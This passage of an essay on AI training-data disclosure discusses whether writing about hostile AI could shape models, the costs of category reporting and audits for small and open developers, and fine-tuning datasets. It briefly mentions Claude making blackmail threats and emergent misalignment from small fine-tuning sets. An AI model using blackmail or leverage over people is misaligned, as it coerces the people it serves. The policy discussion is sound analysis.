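People who write about the dangers of AI might find their work listed beside manifestos and guides to fraud. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI* that such writing could affect models. He told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical". He later added a note to the essay saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make little difference among trillions of tokens. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project welcomed the note. He expected some people to use Turner's idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who speculates about hostile AI.

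Nobody has measured any effect on writers, but the blame could plausibly spread to them. Kutasov and colleagues' technical account concentrates on gaps in Anthropic's own safety training, while the Gulf News headline *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* mentions only the stories. Neutral category names would help a little. It would help more if developers stated beside each figure whether anyone has shown that this kind of text affects models, since for most categories nobody has.

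### Small and open developers

Perault argues that disclosure rules hit startups hardest, because a large company may have thousands of lawyers, while a startup may not even have a general counsel (chief lawyer). He gives no figures, but some can be worked out for a category report. At the price used earlier, labelling a 500-billion-token corpus by machine would cost about $3,300. Labelling a smaller corpus costs less, but a small developer would have to check as many documents by hand as a large one to test the classifier with the same precision. Checking 10,000 documents at a minute each would take one person about a month.

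This would be a nuisance for a small team but probably not a serious barrier, whereas a compulsory audit would be one. Even the cheapest audit, at $300,000, would cost more than eight times as much as training one of Tice and colleagues' models. Brundage and colleagues intend their audits for frontier companies, and a law could require audits only from those companies.

Open developers have a different problem, which is that they take criticism for text that closed developers probably use too. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* points out that journalists and scholars who want to study the whole industry have to examine the datasets that open developers share. The Washington Post, for example, analysed a public web collection called C4 because it could not see what ChatGPT had learned from. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* adds that developers, including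 those who work in the public interest, commonly cite the threat of copyright lawsuits as a reason for sharing less about their data. A disclosure duty that covered every developer would make the scrutiny fairer, and reporting categories instead of named works would add little to the legal risk.

Perault would exempt companies that fine-tune someone else's model, because they can't know how the original developer trained it. That is reasonable for the original data, but he accepts that such companies could disclose what they do know. A startup that has fine-tuned a model on 6,000 conversations knows what is in them. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a dataset of that size can strongly affect a model's behaviour, and a large language model could label all of it in an afternoon.
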